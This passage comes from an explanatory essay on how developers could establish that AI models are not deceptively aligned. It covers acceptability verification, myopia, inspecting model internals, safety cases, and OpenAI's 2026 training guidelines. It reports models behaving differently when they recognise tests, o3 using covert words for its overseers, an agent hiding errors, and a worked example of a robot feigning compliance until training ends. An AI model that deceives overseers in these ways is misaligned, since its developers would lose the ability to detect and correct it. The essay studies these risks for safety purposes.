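Models can also behave better in use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that models that frequently metagame respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests. What a model thought the test was measuring seemed to explain part of the gap. A model may see less reason to obey a warning if it thinks the warning is part of an exercise. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. These results are averages for one kind of behaviour, so they provide little evidence about a model that defects rarely and only when the stakes are high.

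Even if a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, tests can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees observed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards.

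### Verifying a simpler property

If tests cannot establish non-deception, a developer can try to prove something else that implies it. Hubinger calls his version of this approach acceptability verification. The aim is to find a property P such that

if P(π) is true, then C(π) is false

and such that P is easier to check than C. The property can be stricter than necessary. It is acceptable for P to reject some honest policies, provided that developers can still find a useful one that passes.

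For a simple example, take the delivery-round circuits and let P be "no chain of gates or wires leads from the 'watched' bit to the output". A circuit with this property must treat watched and unwatched parcels the same way, so the parcel predicate is false of it in every state. The circuit "first round bit OR second round bit" has P, and a developer can see this from the diagram without running the circuit. The circuit "watched OR NOT watched" is honest because it always delivers, but it lacks P, so the property rejects some honest policies. In a large neural network almost every input is connected to every output, so P would reject nearly every such network.

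In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger applies such a standard during training. An adversary looks for conditions in which the model would act unacceptably. It only has to describe these conditions, not produce an input that meets them. It could describe "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer then examines the model's internal workings to estimate how likely the model would be to act unacceptably in those conditions, and training penalises the model accordingly. The method depends on that estimate, so the overseer needs a property that can be clearly identified inside the model.

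#### Myopia

Hubinger proposes myopia as the property, meaning that the model's objective covers only the current step or episode. A myopic model would lack an objective that extends across training updates, which is one of the necessary conditions for deceptive alignment.

The robot from *Risks from Learned Optimization* shows how myopic a model would need to be. It wants to reach corner B, but the trainers reward corner A and will modify it if it goes to B in either of the first two episodes. Suppose it values a visit in each later episode at γ times a visit in the episode before, with γ between 0 and 1. Going to B at once is worth 1. Waiting until training has ended is worth

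γ² + γ³ + γ⁴

which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.68. If the robot can continue indefinitely after training, waiting is worth γ² / (1 − γ), and the threshold falls to about 0.62. A completely myopic robot, with γ = 0, goes straight to B, where the trainers can see and correct it.

The threshold is much lower when the rewards after training are much larger. If each visit after training is worth 100 times as much as one during training, a robot that can continue indefinitely will wait when γ is above about 0.095. A model that might one day control something very valuable would therefore have to be almost perfectly myopic not to wait.

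#### Objections to myopia

A myopic agent can still follow D. Suppose it gains 0.5 immediately from keeping a parcel and pays an immediate fine of 1 if the supervisor sees it do so. It does best to deliver the parcel when watched and keep it when unwatched, even if it ignores future rewards. Myopia removes the motive for deceptive alignment, but it does not make the parcel predicate false. A developer who wants to rule out D therefore needs another property.

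Developers also cannot establish myopia from behaviour in training. A robot whose goal is to reach A and a patient robot whose goal is to reach B later both go to A. Training with rewards that depend only on the present step does not rule out a far-sighted model, which can earn those rewards too because performing well now helps it carry out its plans. The developer still has to examine the model's internals to find out how much weight it gives to the future.

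It is also difficult to make a model useful without giving it long-term aims, because many tasks require actions whose benefits come only later. A developer could instead reward each action according to whether a far-sighted supervisor approves of it. But the model might earn approval by predicting what a far-sighted planner would do, and if that planner would deceive people, an accurate prediction would include the deception. Christiano's readers encountered the same problem with circuits that have to predict agents.

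Myopia may also be unstable in a model that reasons about copies of itself. A model that cares only about its own episode might still conclude that the copies running in other episodes will choose as it does, and that each would do better if all followed a common plan. Some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating in this situation, so whether a myopic model would cooperate depends on how it makes decisions as well as on what it values.

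### Inspecting the model

The proof of the non-identifiability theorem assumes that all evidence comes from observed behaviour, but a developer who can inspect the model has other evidence. In the smallest case, D is a wire from the "watched" bit and the simplest form of H is a constant, so their circuit diagrams differ even if nobody has tested either policy in an unwatched state.

In a neural network, the developer first has to find the internal signal for being watched. One way is to show the model many watched and unwatched situations and look for a pattern in its activity that separates them. The developer has to invent the unwatched examples, though, so the pattern may instead track whether a situation looks artificial. The developer can then suppress the signal and see whether the model's behaviour becomes worse. If it does, the good behaviour depended on the signal. Otherwise, either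 the good behaviour doesn't depend on being watched or the developer suppressed the wrong signal.

OpenAI's study of o3 suggests that an inspector could easily miss the right signal, even when a model's reasoning is written in words. During training, o3 began using "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers noticed this only by reading a great deal of text by hand. In the five test environments they studied, o3 also mentioned "Redwood", an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI".

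Santos-Grueiro thinks inspection might get round the theorem, but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a shallow rule that happens to work in the tests. Cryptographers have also shown that someone can hide behaviour in certain models so that no efficient procedure can detect it, which means no efficient method of inspection will work on every model. This result doesn't establish how well inspection works on models whose developers were not trying to hide anything.

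### Arguing from the training process

Developers can also argue that training gave the model no reason to become deceptive. This argument is usually one part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI developer could include. Some hold that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that control measures would prevent it. Others hold that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and these are the arguments that need non-deception as a premise.

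Developers have treated the premise that a model is not deceptive as difficult to establish from the start. In sketches published in 2024, Anthropic imagined a future model so capable that nobody could rule out sabotage of tests or monitoring. Its developers might have circumstantial evidence that the model was not strategically deceptive, but no simple argument that it was not.

#### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

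OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration and doubts that one can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later deployment inside or outside the company.

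Several of the measures bear directly on deception:

- People and AI agents review the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, so that training does not reward cheating.
- Developers track how often a model recognises tests, and stop the run if the rate passes a set threshold.
- Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so training does not push the model to make that reasoning look good.

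Removing rewards for deception addresses cases like the one Lang and colleagues describe, in which an agent gets a higher rating by hiding errors, but it does not exclude every deceptive policy. Training without unwatched states may still produce D, although nothing rewards keeping parcels. The argument therefore also needs a premise about which of two policies training tends to select when both earn equal reward, such as a bias against unnecessary computation. A deceptively aligned model is even harder to exclude, because it does whatever training rewards. OpenAI's study of o3 makes a similar point, that a model might pass alignment training by reasoning about what the graders want rather than what users need.

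The threshold on test recognition is limited too, because developers can measure only the recognition they can detect. A falling rate could mean that the model still recognizes tests but its written reasoning no longer shows it. Keeping the reasoning away from graders makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was uneasy about arguing for safety by listing risks one at a time. He also wanted an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if something prevented it or the model strategically abandoned it. Counting attempts would bring the guidelines closer to definitions of deception based on what an agent tries to do.

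The concern about lists also applies to an earlier example. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes how his team combined a few dozen small claims into separate arguments that each of nine pathways to harm was unlikely. If each pathway independently had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 9 per cent, not counting any pathway that nobody listed.

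#### Checking the claims from outside

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess parts of its safety work. As *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, reports, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
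3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will have access to training data, records of flagged behaviour and intermediate versions of the models, and will publish its conclusions. A separate organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals.

The strength of the evidence from the clean records in claims 2 and 3 depends on the claim about detectable reasoning. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a model has a 10 per cent probability of being subversive, and then finds no trace of subversion. If a subversive model would leave a visible trace 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 1.1 per cent. If it would leave one half the time, the probability falls to 5.3 per cent, and if it would never leave one, the probability stays at 10 per cent. Assessors can estimate how often subversion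 would be detected by training models to misbehave and counting how many they catch, but a model that became subversive on its own may be easier or harder to catch.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what models can access. Those restrictions are meant to hold whether or not the model is deceptive. As models gain wider access in deployment, the company expects to depend more on their alignment, which would make its safety argument depend more on the premise that they are not deceptive.
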